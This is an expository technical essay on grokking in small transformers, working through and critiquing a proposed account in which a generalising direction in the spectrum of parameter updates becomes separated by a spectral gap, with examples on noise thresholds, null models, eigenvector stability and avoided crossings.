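# Grokking as the opening of a spectral gap: whether a generalising direction can be present but not separated from other training signals

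## Grokking and the spectral terms needed to discuss it

Grokking is a long delay between when a neural network fits its training data and when it answers correctly on unseen data, ending in a fast rise in test accuracy. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of error, on a batch of examples. A network with enough parameters can bring the loss close to zero by storing the examples one by one. In grokking, a network that has fit its training data but still fails on unseen data improves greatly with more training, after thousands of steps with no apparent progress. Usually, more training is expected to help little at that stage.

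Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Their best-known run trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

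### Addition modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 shows the same effect in a few thousand steps. It works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 is 3. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 290,000 parameters on half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the other half. The network receives the numbers as 97 unrelated symbols, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so it can learn about addition only from the sums.

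By about step 500 the network has memorised the training half. Test accuracy reaches 90 per cent only at about step 2,900, averaged over three runs, and then climbs past 98. Each step uses 512 pairs from the same set of about 4,700, so the network has seen each training pair about 50 times when it has memorised them and about 300 times when it generalises. *Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, reports similar snapshots of a transformer on modular addition. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on the training data and 10 per cent on the rest after 1,000 steps, and 100 per cent on both after 20,000.

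The length of the delay depends heavily on the training settings and the amount of data. When Xu varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, the mean time to generalise fell from about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate to about 200 at the highest, where memorising and generalising overlap and there is hardly any delay. Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, and found that reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise nearly together. Xu's network failed to generalise on some tasks under the settings that work for addition. It memorised a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab modulo 97 but never passed 78 per cent accuracy on the test half.

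### Weight decay

Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. In AdamW, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, one step has two parts:

new θ = θ − (gradient part) − ηωθ

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and ω for the strength of the decay. In Xu's addition runs η is 0.001 and ω is 1, so the decay removes a thousandth of each parameter at every step. A parameter that received no gradient would lose half its size in about 700 steps, and more than nine tenths of it between step 500 and step 2,900. The gradient has to offset this shrinkage to maintain a solution, and it has more to offset when the solution needs large parameters.

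Grokking often depends on weight decay, but not always. Across four operations, all twelve of Xu's runs with weight decay generalised, while only one of the twelve matching runs without it did, at step 41,700. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 does not grok without some form of regularisation, such as weight decay. Its main run lasted 40,000 steps. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step division run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that, on addition modulo 97 with 40 per cent of the pairs, networks with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps, while those without it overfitted for a long time and then generalised slowly.

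Most likely, weight decay shortens the delay before generalisation, often enormously, and "does not grok without it" often means "does not grok within the steps allowed". Any explanation of grokking must therefore also explain how models can generalise without weight decay.

Once the network has generalised, it can do without weight decay. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) took a transformer that had grokked a different task (tracking how deeply a string of brackets is nested) and trained it further under several settings. Test accuracy was 98.2 per cent with weight decay kept on and 97.3 per cent with it switched off.

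### Eigenvalues, singular values and gaps

The state of a network with only two parameters can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and each update, the change from one recorded step to the next, can be drawn as an arrow. If the last two updates were (2, 1) and (2, −1), the network moved two units to the right both times, but it moved one unit up the first time and one unit down the second.

The arrows can be stacked as the rows of a matrix, whose singular values measure how much movement lies along each of its main directions. The singular value, or strength, is √(2² + 2²), about 2.83, for left–right and √(1² + 1²), about 1.41, for up–down. The up and down movements cancel in the network's position but still count towards strength, so a direction can be strong even if the network has made no net movement along it.

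The inner product of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The inner product of (2, 1) with itself is 5, and with (2, −1) it is 3. The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between every pair of updates, including each update with itself, so here it has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Applying this Gram matrix to every point of a circle of radius 1 gives an ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees, whose half-axes have lengths 8 and 2. These lengths are the eigenvalues, and they are the squares of the strengths 2.83 and 1.41. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are always the squared strengths, so a small table of inner products is enough to study the movement of a network with millions of parameters.

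The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its eigenvalues or singular values, largest first, and a spectral gap is the distance between two adjacent values in that list. In the example, the gap between the eigenvalues is 6 as a difference and 4 as a ratio, while the gap between the singular values is about 1.41 as a difference and 2 as a ratio.

If the updates are instead (2, 2) and (2, −2), the Gram matrix has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Both eigenvalues are 8, so the ellipse becomes a circle, which has no long axis. The network still moves to the right with strength 2.83, but it moves just as strongly in every other direction, so nothing in the matrix distinguishes "right" from the rest. A direction can therefore be present at full strength without being separated from the others.

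### Four matrices with four spectra

Writers on grokking discuss the spectra of at least four matrices. The sizes below are for the addition network, with a window of ten updates.

| Matrix | Size | What its main directions are | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix of recent updates | 10 × 10 | combinations of recent updates, hence directions of parameter change | the network has lately moved a lot that way |
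| Weight matrix of a layer | 128 × 128 for an attention matrix | directions in the signals that pass through the layer | the layer amplifies that part of the signal |
| Hessian of the loss | about 290,000 × 290,000 | directions of parameter change | the loss curves steeply that way |
| Neural tangent kernel | one row per training pair and possible answer | patterns across the examples | training fits that pattern quickly |

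The update Gram matrix describes how the parameters have moved during training, while a weight matrix is part of the network's current state. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, including in directions the network has never moved. The neural tangent kernel differs from these because it compares examples, so its eigenvectors are not directions of parameter change. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on two examples, and it measures how much a training step on one would change the output on the other.

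The four are linked. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) approximates the Hessian's eigenvalues as those of the kernel divided by the number of examples. Under further assumptions about the training algorithm and the gradient, Xu derives that a gap in the Hessian produces a gap at the same position in the updates, but with the directions in reverse order, so that the flattest directions accumulate the most movement. Even where the derivation holds, then, the strongest direction in one spectrum is among the weakest in the other.

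Gaps in two of these spectra can change in opposite directions during training. On the bracket task, Xu tracked a query matrix, one of the weight matrices inside the attention mechanism. The ratio of its first singular value to its second was between 1.09 and 1.19 at the step where the network grokked, and in the thousands by the end of training. In the Gram matrix of updates from the same task, the difference between the second and third eigenvalues shrank 33-fold on average between early training and the grokking step. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) finds that the spectra of updates, of displacement from the starting point and of weight matrices change at consistent times, but agreement in timing is much weaker than having the same gap. The statement "the gap opened" means little unless the reader knows which matrix the gap belongs to, where in the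 list it sits, and whether it is a difference or a ratio.

### The account and the picture it replaces

A generalising direction is a direction of parameter change that lowers the loss on both training data and unseen data, while a memorising direction lowers only the training loss. In Xu's account, from March 2026, the network's updates already contain a generalising direction during the delay, well above the level of noise, but its strength is close to that of other directions, so no gap separates it from them. On this account, test accuracy rises when a gap opens, either because the generalising direction has slowly gained strength or because weight decay has weakened the memorising one.

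Xu presents this as a remark that interprets results about how eigenvalues move, not as a theorem about grokking, so it needs separate evidence.

The older picture, of a signal rising out of noise, comes from a result in random matrix theory by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché about a weak pattern in noisy, high-dimensional data. *EigenTrack* (2025) summarises the result as saying that the pattern's eigenvalue stays among the eigenvalues that noise alone produces, indistinguishable from them, until the pattern exceeds a critical strength and its eigenvalue separates from the rest.

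Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, work out a version of this picture for grokking. They study two-layer networks on problems where the answer depends on only a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional input. Early in training, the network does not learn the harder of these directions. If there are enough examples per input dimension (about six, in their one-neuron illustration), the Hessian then develops a negative eigenvalue outside the main mass of its spectrum. The loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, which is partly aligned with the hidden directions. Gradient descent can follow this eigenvector to lower loss, and the test error falls. Montanari and Wang prove the change in the Hessian's spectrum, but connect it to the later fall in test error by a heuristic argument, which their simulations support.

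This account also describes a gap that opens, but the gap is in the Hessian and separates signal from noise. Xu argues that noise is irrelevant to the gap in the update Gram matrix, which separates one signal from another. Xu estimates that in two language models, with 51 million and 124 million parameters, even the weakest direction in the window was at least nine times as strong as the noise threshold, the level below which a direction cannot be distinguished from the random effects of batch selection.

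That estimate may not apply to the networks that grok. The weakest strengths were 12 or more in the language models but can be as low as 0.14 in the small arithmetic transformers, so the threshold for those transformers must be estimated separately.

The two pictures also differ on what an observer could find during the delay. If the signal is still buried in noise, the spectrum contains no trace of it. If the signal is present but unseparated, the spectrum does not single it out either, but testing each recent direction of movement on unseen data should reveal it.

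Xu's account thus contains three claims, and any of them could be false while another holds:

1. The direction is present. Before test accuracy rises, the recent updates contain a direction that lowers the loss on unseen data, at a strength above the noise threshold.
2. It is unseparated. Its strength lies so close to that of its neighbours that no gap in the spectrum of the updates sets it apart.
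3. Separation is what brings generalisation. The opening of the gap causes the rise in test accuracy, and does not merely accompany it or follow from it.

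## How a gap is measured in a network's parameter updates

The claims that a generalising direction is present, unseparated and later set apart all refer to one list of numbers, the strengths of the network's recent updates. Xu computes the list, and the gap in it, as follows:

1. Record the last W updates. W is usually 10, and each update is a vector with one coordinate for each of the p tracked parameters.
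2. Stack the updates as the rows of a matrix X, with W rows and p columns, and form the update Gram matrix, G = XXᵀ.
3. Take the square roots of its eigenvalues to get the strengths, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_W.
4. Divide each strength by the next one down. The gap position k* is the value of j for which σⱼ/σⱼ₊₁ is largest.
5. Report the two strengths on either side of the gap as a ratio, R, and as a difference, g.

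The window then moves forward by one update, and repeating the calculation at each position gives R and g as curves over training.

Suppose a network has four parameters and its last four updates were (6, 5, 2, 1), (6, 5, −2, −1), (6, −5, 2, −1) and (6, −5, −2, 1). The first parameter moved steadily upwards. The second rose twice and then fell twice, and the other two made smaller moves back and forth. The inner product of the first two updates is 36 + 25 − 4 − 1 = 56, and the full Gram matrix is:

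| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 66 | 56 | 14 | 8 |
| **2nd** | 56 | 66 | 8 | 14 |
| **3rd** | 14 | 8 | 66 | 56 |
| **4th** | 8 | 14 | 56 | 66 |

Its eigenvalues are 144, 100, 16 and 4, so the strengths are 12, 10, 4 and 2. The ratios between neighbouring strengths are 1.2, 2.5 and 2. The second ratio is the largest, so the gap position is 2, with R = 2.5 and g = 6. The two leading directions are well separated from the rest but only slightly separated from each other.

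Halving the learning rate would reduce the strengths to 6, 5, 2 and 1. R would still be 2.5, but g would fall to 3. So g can fall just because the parameters are changing more slowly, whereas R changes only when the relative strengths change.

The list has at most W entries, because X has only W rows. Ten updates can therefore reveal at most ten directions, even in a network with a hundred million parameters. If a network always moves along a generalising and a memorising direction in the same proportion, the two appear in the list as a single mixed direction.

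### Choosing the gap position

Taking the largest ratio works badly when the weakest strengths are tiny. If the weakest strength in the example fell from 2 to 1, the ratios would be 1.2, 2.5 and 4, and k* would jump from 2 to 3, although the three stronger directions had not changed. Xu ran into this problem in the small arithmetic transformers, where σ₉ = 0.28 and σ₁₀ = 0.14 give a ratio of 2 and gap positions of 8 or 9.

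Xu's remedy is to multiply each ratio by that direction's share of the total strength, σⱼ/(σ₁ + … + σ_W), and to skip positions where the next strength is a negligible fraction of σ₁. With strengths of 12, 10, 4 and 1, the weighted scores are 0.53, 0.93 and 0.59, which puts the gap back at position 2. But the weighting also favours position 1, which always has the largest share. In the grokking runs, the weighting raised the number of final gaps at position 1 from 4 of 12 to 9 of 12, and the rule itself may explain part of that increase.

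Xu also uses k* in two ways. The formal definition is the position of the largest ratio. Elsewhere, k* means the position whose ratio correlates most strongly with the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) during training. In the experiments Xu compares, the second definition gives a position one further down the list. Xu's explanation is that the largest ratio marks a gap that has already settled, while directions are still changing places at the next position.

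The second convention makes the evidence harder to interpret. It selects the position with the best correlation from up to nine candidates, so a strong correlation there is partly due to the selection.

### Measurements in two language models

Xu tested the method on two language models, neither of which groks. TinyStories 51M is an eight-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. GPT-2 124M is the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Xu trained it on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and switched to another, OpenWebText, at step 17,800.

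| | TinyStories 51M | GPT-2 124M |
|---|---|---|
| Most common position of the largest ratio | 1 (56 of 72 windows) | 2 (21 of 41 windows) |
| Largest ratio R: mean, peak | 2.17, 5.90 | 1.73, 2.86 |
| Position best correlated with validation loss | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio at that position: mean, peak | 1.36, 1.79 | 1.08, 1.12 |
| Correlation of R with validation loss, same window | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Best correlation at any time shift | 0.67, loss five windows ahead | 0.66, no shift |

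The correlations are absolute values. The gap position also moves during training. In GPT-2 it was mostly 3 before the text changed and 2 after.

In TinyStories, the loss changed five windows before the gap did. If the gap drove learning, it should have changed first. Xu points out that the Gram matrix summarises past updates and therefore lags. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that this measurement cannot show that the gap came first.

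The order also depends on the length of the window. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper on the same two models, compared the validation loss with the ratio at the second convention's position. In TinyStories, the loss led by one recorded step with W = 10, and the ratio led by one with W = 20. In GPT-2, the loss led by one step with W = 10, and a different ratio, σ₁/σ₂, led by two with W = 30. The choice of window cannot change what happened inside the network, so at least part of the apparent order comes from the method. One possible cause is the way windows are dated. The companion paper indexes each window by its first update, and if the plotted curves do the same, longer windows include more updates from after the plotted step.

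The length of the average update, a simpler measure that shows only how fast the network is drifting, sometimes tracks the loss as well as the gap ratio does. The companion paper compared it with σ₂/σ₃ in four TinyStories runs, and each measure correlated better with the loss in two of them. In GPT-2, σ₃/σ₄ correlated clearly better with the loss than update length did (0.87 against 0.60). But the sign of that correlation changed twice, from about −0.95 late in the first phase to +0.83 after the change of text, and then to −0.75 once the model began to overfit. A wide gap therefore accompanied low loss in some phases and high loss in others. Xu concedes that, at this scale, the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss.

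The position of the gap is at least fairly repeatable. When Xu split each GPT-2 window into odd and even updates, the gap fell in the same position in both halves for 42 of 50 windows, and most mismatches came just after the text changed.

### The Muon comparison

Muon is an optimiser that makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update nearly equal. Xu trained the TinyStories network with Muon and reports k* = 1 and R of about 3 to 5, compared with k* = 2 and R of about 10 to 30 with AdamW. Both networks reached a validation loss of about 1.2.

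Xu's conclusion that the gap position depends on the optimiser rests on weak evidence. Muon's learning rate was five times AdamW's for most of the weights, and Xu calls the results preliminary. The positions reported for the two optimisers may also follow different conventions. The position reported for AdamW, 2, matches the one best correlated with the loss, but AdamW's largest ratio was usually at position 1. If the position reported for Muon, 1, is that of its largest ratio, then the gap defined this way is usually at position 1 for both optimisers.

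The AdamW ratios of 10 to 30 are also far above the mean of 2.17 in the earlier table, although the networks are of the same kind. This is probably because the Muon comparison used updates from single training steps, while the earlier measurements used longer intervals.

### Is every direction signal?

Xu's account needs the generalising direction to stand well above the noise from batch selection, and Xu argues that all ten measured directions do.

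The standard model treats the noise as an independent random number in every coordinate of every update, with standard deviation ν. The squared length of each noisy update is then close to pν². In millions of dimensions, two such updates are nearly at right angles, so G has about pν² on its diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Noise alone therefore gives W strengths that are all close to ν√p, with a very small spread. A signal of strength d stands out from that spread once d exceeds the noise threshold:

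d_crit = ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4)

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition for a very long, narrow matrix. Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, proved a version of it, with W in place of W − 1, for matrices whose numbers of rows and columns both grow without limit but at very different rates. The matrix here has only ten rows, so the result is an approximate guide.

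Xu concludes that every direction is signal, because even the weakest observed strength in each window is well above d_crit. This does not follow, because the threshold applies to a signal's strength before noise is added, and the observed strengths include noise. Pure noise has observed strengths of about ν√p, which is (p/(W − 1))^(1/4) times d_crit, or about 65 times d_crit for both models.

Ten directions of pure noise would therefore exceed the threshold 65-fold, which is more than any measured window did. The measured values range from 8 to 62.5 in TinyStories (median 53) and from 23 to 63 in GPT-2 (median 56).

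The threshold also contains an arithmetical error. Xu bounds ν by η/√(Bp), where B is the batch size. With the paper's inputs (η = 0.001, B = 20, p = 1.6 × 10⁸ and W = 10), d_crit comes to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, but Xu prints 0.2 to 1.5. The lower end of that range corresponds to a much larger noise level, ν ≈ η. If the printed thresholds are right, pure noise would have strengths 65 times as large, or about 13 to 98, similar to the weakest strengths Xu reports, which are about 12 to 80.

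### How large the noise could be

The bound on ν assumes that the total noise in an update doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Adam, on which AdamW is built, violates this assumption because it divides each coordinate's gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient, so each coordinate can move by up to about η per step. If noise alone moved every coordinate by about η, the squared length of an update in the TinyStories model would be about pη² ≈ 160, close to the smallest eigenvalue Xu reports for that model, about 150.

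Momentum lowers the noise estimate because Adam averages each gradient with earlier ones. At the usual setting of 0.9, this cuts the noise in a single step to about a twentieth, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of around 9. So if each row of X is a single training step, even the weakest direction is well above the noise.

But each row probably covers many steps rather than one. Xu defines an update as the change over one step, while the companion paper takes differences between checkpoints saved 200 steps apart. The reported sizes also fit the longer interval. At GPT-2's fine-tuning learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, one step has a squared length of at most about 0.15, so a window of ten such steps could not have the smallest eigenvalue of 600 that Xu reports.

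Over 200 steps, independent noise accumulates like a random walk, to a squared length of up to 200 × pη², or about 33,000 in TinyStories. Momentum no longer reduces the total much, because it spreads each step's noise over the following steps without removing it. The 33,000 figure uses the 163 million coordinates in Xu's update vector for this model, although the model has 51 million parameters. Using 51 million lowers the limit to about 10,000. The true noise must be well below either figure, since the smallest eigenvalue is about 150, but noise could account for all of the movement in the weakest directions.

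The GPT-2 results support Xu better. At the fine-tuning learning rate, the same ceiling is about 30, far below 600, so ordinary batch noise is too small to explain even the weakest direction in the windows after the change of text. This argument does not cover windows that include part of the first phase, which used a different learning rate.

The companion paper, from the same month, describes the directions below the gap in these two models as dominated by random noise. The claim that the gap separates one signal from another is therefore a later interpretation of similar measurements, and the TinyStories figures do not show which interpretation is correct.

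### Detecting a signal and recovering its direction

Even a signal that passes d_crit may be little help in finding a generalising direction. Each signal in X has a pattern over time, with W entries, and a direction in parameter space, with p entries. Feldman proved that just above the threshold, the measured pattern over time partly matches the true one, but the measured direction in parameter space is almost unrelated to the true direction.

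For a matrix the size of the TinyStories one, the time pattern can be recovered much more accurately than the parameter direction. By the formulas in Feldman's paper, a signal at twice the threshold d_crit would have a measured time pattern with a cosine of about 0.97 to the true one, where 1 means perfect agreement. The cosine for the parameter direction would be only about 0.03, within two degrees of a right angle, because the noise across 163 million coordinates outweighs the signal. To recover the parameter direction even roughly, the signal must be about as strong as the noise, ν√p, which is 65 times d_crit.

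Testing each measured direction on unseen data during the delay could miss a generalising direction, even one that easily exceeds d_crit, because the measured direction would be mostly noise.

### The noise in networks that grok

Xu applied the threshold only to the two language models, so the runs that grok need a separate estimate. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) describes typical settings for such runs: about 300,000 parameters, a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and checkpoints every 100 to 200 steps. With these settings, the noise eigenvalue is at most about 30 to 60, which corresponds to strengths of 5 to 8. The weakest strengths in the small arithmetic transformers are far lower, so the actual noise must also be far below this limit.

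The spectrum gives a better estimate. Independent noise of constant size adds about the same amount, pν², to every eigenvalue, so pν² cannot exceed the smallest eigenvalue. When σ₁₀ is 0.14, the noise contributes at most 0.02 to each eigenvalue. The eigenvalue for σ₉ = 0.28 is 0.08, so at least three quarters of the movement in even that weak direction is not independent noise. This is more direct evidence of structured movement in a grokking network than d_crit, provided that the noise is independent from one update to the next and equally large in all ten updates.

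### Why the null model is too easy to reject

A large ratio could also arise by chance, so Xu compares R with a null model in which all directions have equal strength and only random fluctuations separate them. Under this model, with W = 10 and p = 10⁸, the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues is below about 1.0006 in 95 per cent of cases. Xu treats any ratio above 1.01 as significant at the one-in-a-million level. The observed ratios range from 1.08 to 5.9, all well above that threshold.

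A gap at position 1 can pass the test against the null model even if the network has learned nothing, because the null model assumes that updates are independent and momentum makes them depend on each other. With momentum set to 0.9, each update retains nine tenths of the one before, so successive updates made of pure noise have a correlation of 0.9, and updates two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81. For ten such updates, σ₁ is about 2.2 times σ₂, which is a clear gap, and σ₂ is about 1.7 times σ₃.

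The size of this effect depends on the recording interval. Between checkpoints 200 steps apart, momentum leaves a correlation of only about 2.5 per cent between neighbouring updates, which is too small to explain the ratios in TinyStories (a mean R of 2.17 and a peak σ₂/σ₃ of about 1.8). Yet even this correlation gives a largest eigenvalue ratio of about 1.014, which would be overwhelming evidence of a gap under Xu's rule. In the Muon comparison, which used single steps, AdamW's ratios of 10 to 30 are well above anything that momentum of 0.9 would produce. Muon's ratios of 3 to 5 are weaker evidence of a gap, because at a momentum of 0.95, a common choice for Muon, noise alone would give about 3.1 if the optimiser's other adjustments left the correlations unchanged.

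*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) reports a stronger version of the problem in a network's parameter values than in its updates. It proves that when a long random walk with no preferred direction takes place in a space of very many dimensions, about 60 per cent of the variance lies along one direction and about 80 per cent along two. The spectrum from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift.

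Drift can also produce a gap in the updates. If a network moves by the same amount in one direction at every update, and the rest of each update is independent noise of equal size, the first strength is larger than the others, which are about equal. A drift about 60 per cent as long as the noise in each update is enough to produce TinyStories's mean ratio of 2.17. The gap at position 1 would then separate signal from noise, as in the older account that Xu rejects.

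The eigenvalues below the gap vary far more than they would under equal and independent noise, however, which counts in Xu's favour. In one TinyStories window, their standard deviation was 69 per cent of their mean, whereas such noise would give about 0.1 per cent. Xu attributes the difference to Adam, which scales the noise differently in different coordinates. But by a formula in Xu's later analysis, uneven scaling would produce a spread of only a few per cent. The lower directions must therefore contain real signal, noise correlated over time, or noise whose size changes within the window, and rejecting the null model does not show which of these is present.

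A better null model would start from the network itself. Prakash and Martin (2026) do this for weight matrices in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They randomise each matrix element by element and fit the resulting spectrum with the distribution expected from pure noise. This would not be enough for updates, because shuffling the entries of X would destroy the correlations that momentum creates and make the spectrum too flat again. A fair comparison would pass random gradients of realistic size through the same optimiser, with the same momentum, learning rates and recording interval. Training two copies of a network from one checkpoint with different batches would measure the noise more directly, because any difference between their updates would come from the batches.

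## Whether an unseparated direction is unstable, and whether that slows learning

Even if every direction in the window is signal, as Xu argues, and one of them generalises, the missing gap would still have to affect the network. Xu reasons that a direction without a gap around it is unstable, so it turns a great deal as the window moves on, and that an unstable direction contributes little to learning. The claim about instability comes from a theorem about eigenvectors and holds with some qualifications, but the claim about learning has much less support.

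### The Davis–Kahan theorem

A slight change to a symmetric matrix usually turns its eigenvectors, and the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far. Let A be the original matrix and E the change. Take one eigenvalue of A, and call its distance from the nearest other eigenvalue of A the gap. If the matching eigenvector turns by an angle θ, then

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

where ‖E‖ is the size of the change, meaning the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. This form of the theorem comes from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The classical form has no factor of 2, but it measures the gap from an eigenvalue of A to the eigenvalues of A + E, which are harder to know in advance. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares ‖E‖ to noise and the gap to the strength of a signal, so that the eigenvectors become less reliable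 as the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to show the effect. Its diagonal entries are 1 + gap and 1, and its off-diagonal entries are 0, so its eigenvectors lie along the horizontal and vertical axes. Changing both off-diagonal entries to 0.01 makes ‖E‖ equal to 0.01.

| Gap between the eigenvalues | How far the eigenvectors turn | Most that the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
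| 0.001 | 44° | 90° (no limit) |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 1 | 0.6° | 1.1° |

The matrix with the smallest gap stretches a circle into an ellipse that is still almost a circle. A light squeeze can turn the long axis of such an ellipse to a new direction, whereas a long, thin ellipse keeps its axis.

The theorem also covers groups of eigenvectors. Two directions can be hard to tell apart even when the plane that contains them is easy to find. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 144, 139, 16 and 4, and the change has size 5. The eigenvectors for 144 and 139 could turn to any angle within their shared plane, because their eigenvalues are only 5 apart. But the plane would tilt by less than 7 degrees, because those two eigenvalues are at least 123 away from the others.

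Xu states the theorem using A's own gap and without the factor of 2, and an example from Yu and colleagues shows that this form is false. In the example, A has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and these change to slightly less than 2 and exactly 2. The larger eigenvalue now belongs to the vertical axis instead of the horizontal one, so the top eigenvector has turned by 90 degrees. Xu's version takes the square root of the sum of E's squared entries, here about 1.41, and divides it by the gap of 2. That limits the sine of the angle to about 0.71, and so the angle to 45 degrees. The missing factor doesn't undermine the general argument, but it matters for the stability coefficient that Xu builds on the theorem.

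### Small gaps allow large turns without forcing them

The theorem gives only an upper limit. In the 2 × 2 example, adding the 0.01 to the top-left entry instead of the off-diagonal ones would leave both eigenvectors unchanged, even with a gap of 0.001.

Random changes often turn eigenvectors much less than the limit allows. *Eigenvector Under Random Perturbation* (2017) gives cases in which the leading eigenvectors stay well determined although the gap is much smaller than ‖E‖. Informally, this is because a random change affects all the eigenvectors mildly instead of a few severely. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a bound that works with smaller gaps when the change is uncorrelated with the matrix. Neither result applies automatically to a moving window of updates, because each new update comes from the same training run as those already in the window.

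For the moving window, Xu derives a formula that shows exactly what causes a turn. At each move, one update enters the window and another leaves. Let a_j be the coordinate of the entering update along direction j, b_j that of the leaving update, and λ_j the eigenvalue of direction j. To a first approximation, direction k turns towards direction j by an angle, in radians, of

(a_j a_k − b_j b_k) / (λ_k − λ_j)

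A small gap makes the denominator small, but the turn also depends on the numerator. If the entering and leaving updates have the same coordinates, or if each lies entirely along a single direction, the numerator is zero and the directions do not turn. Xu is therefore right that unseparated directions can turn quickly, but whether they do in a given training run needs to be measured.

### Avoided crossings

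In Xu's account, a generalising direction overtakes others in strength, so two eigenvalues must at some point come close together, though they will almost never be equal. When a symmetric matrix changes continuously with one parameter, such as time, its eigenvalue curves normally do not cross unless the problem has some special symmetry. *Eigenvalue Repulsion* (Trefethen, 2026) traces this result to John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner in the early days of quantum mechanics.

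The 2 × 2 case shows why. If the diagonal entries are a and c and both off-diagonal entries are b, the eigenvalues differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is zero only if a = c and b = 0. Over time, a and c may well become equal, but the eigenvalues meet only if b is also zero at that moment.

Suppose the eigenvalue for a memorising direction starts at 110 and falls by 0.05 per update, while the one for a generalising direction starts at 90 and rises by 0.05. With b = 0, they meet at 100 after 200 updates. With b = 0.5, they come no closer than 100.5 and 99.5 before moving apart again, which physicists call an avoided crossing.

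The eigenvectors change places during the approach. The one with the larger eigenvalue starts almost along the memorising direction, lies halfway between the memorising and generalising directions when the two eigenvalues are closest, and ends almost along the generalising direction. It turns by nearly 90 degrees while those two directions stay fixed, because the amount the network moves along each one changes.

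Xu underestimates this turn when the coupling b is weak. The paper's formula for the turn while the gap is below some value g₀ is arctan(g_min/g₀), where g_min is the smallest gap. In the example, g_min is 1, so with g₀ = 10 the formula gives about 6 degrees, but the eigenvectors turn by about 84 degrees in those 200 or so updates. Weaker coupling makes the exchange more complete and more sudden.

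The mathematics assumes continuous change, but a window that advances by whole updates changes in jumps, so two eigenvalues could also pass each other between one recorded window and the next.

### When a gap counts as opening

Xu defines a gap opening as a time t* at which the gap g, taken as a difference between strengths, is zero and starting to grow:

g(t*) = 0 and dg/dt > 0 at t*

Taken literally, the definition describes something that almost never happens. Avoided crossings keep neighbouring strengths from becoming exactly equal, and g can be zero only when all the strengths in the window are equal. This is because the ratio at the gap position is the largest, so if it is 1, every other ratio is 1 too. A usable definition would fix one position in the list and count an opening when the gap there grows from small to large.

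An opening does not guarantee any progress on unseen data. By Xu's own condition, the validation loss falls along the newly separated direction v only if

(v · ∇L_train)(v · ∇L_val) > 0

where ∇L_train and ∇L_val are the gradients of the training and validation losses. The product is positive for a generalising direction. A memorising direction can pull away from its neighbours just as easily, and that gap would open with no gain in test accuracy.

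### The stability coefficient

To turn the Davis–Kahan limit into a number for each direction, Xu defines the stability coefficient

α_j = 1 − C‖ΔG‖² / gap_j²

and sets it to 0 when the formula gives a negative value. ΔG is the change in the update Gram matrix when the window moves by one update. The quantity gap_j is the difference between the eigenvalue of direction j and the nearest other eigenvalue. C is a constant, and Xu says that C = 1 is enough.

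The earlier four-parameter network had eigenvalues of 144, 100, 16 and 4. If ‖ΔG‖ is 10, the two strongest directions, whose nearest gap is 44, have a coefficient of 0.95, and the two weakest, whose nearest gap is 12, have a coefficient of 0.31. If the second direction's strength then rises from 10 to 11.8, its eigenvalue becomes about 139, only 5 below the largest, and the coefficient of both strong directions falls to 0. The two weakest directions keep their coefficient of 0.31, so they now count as more stable than directions several times as strong.

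Setting C = 1 also omits the factor of 2. If sin θ is at most 2‖E‖/gap, the formula needs C = 4 to give a lower bound on the squared cosine of the turn angle θ. A direction with a coefficient of 0.82 under C = 1 would have a coefficient of 0.28 under C = 4.

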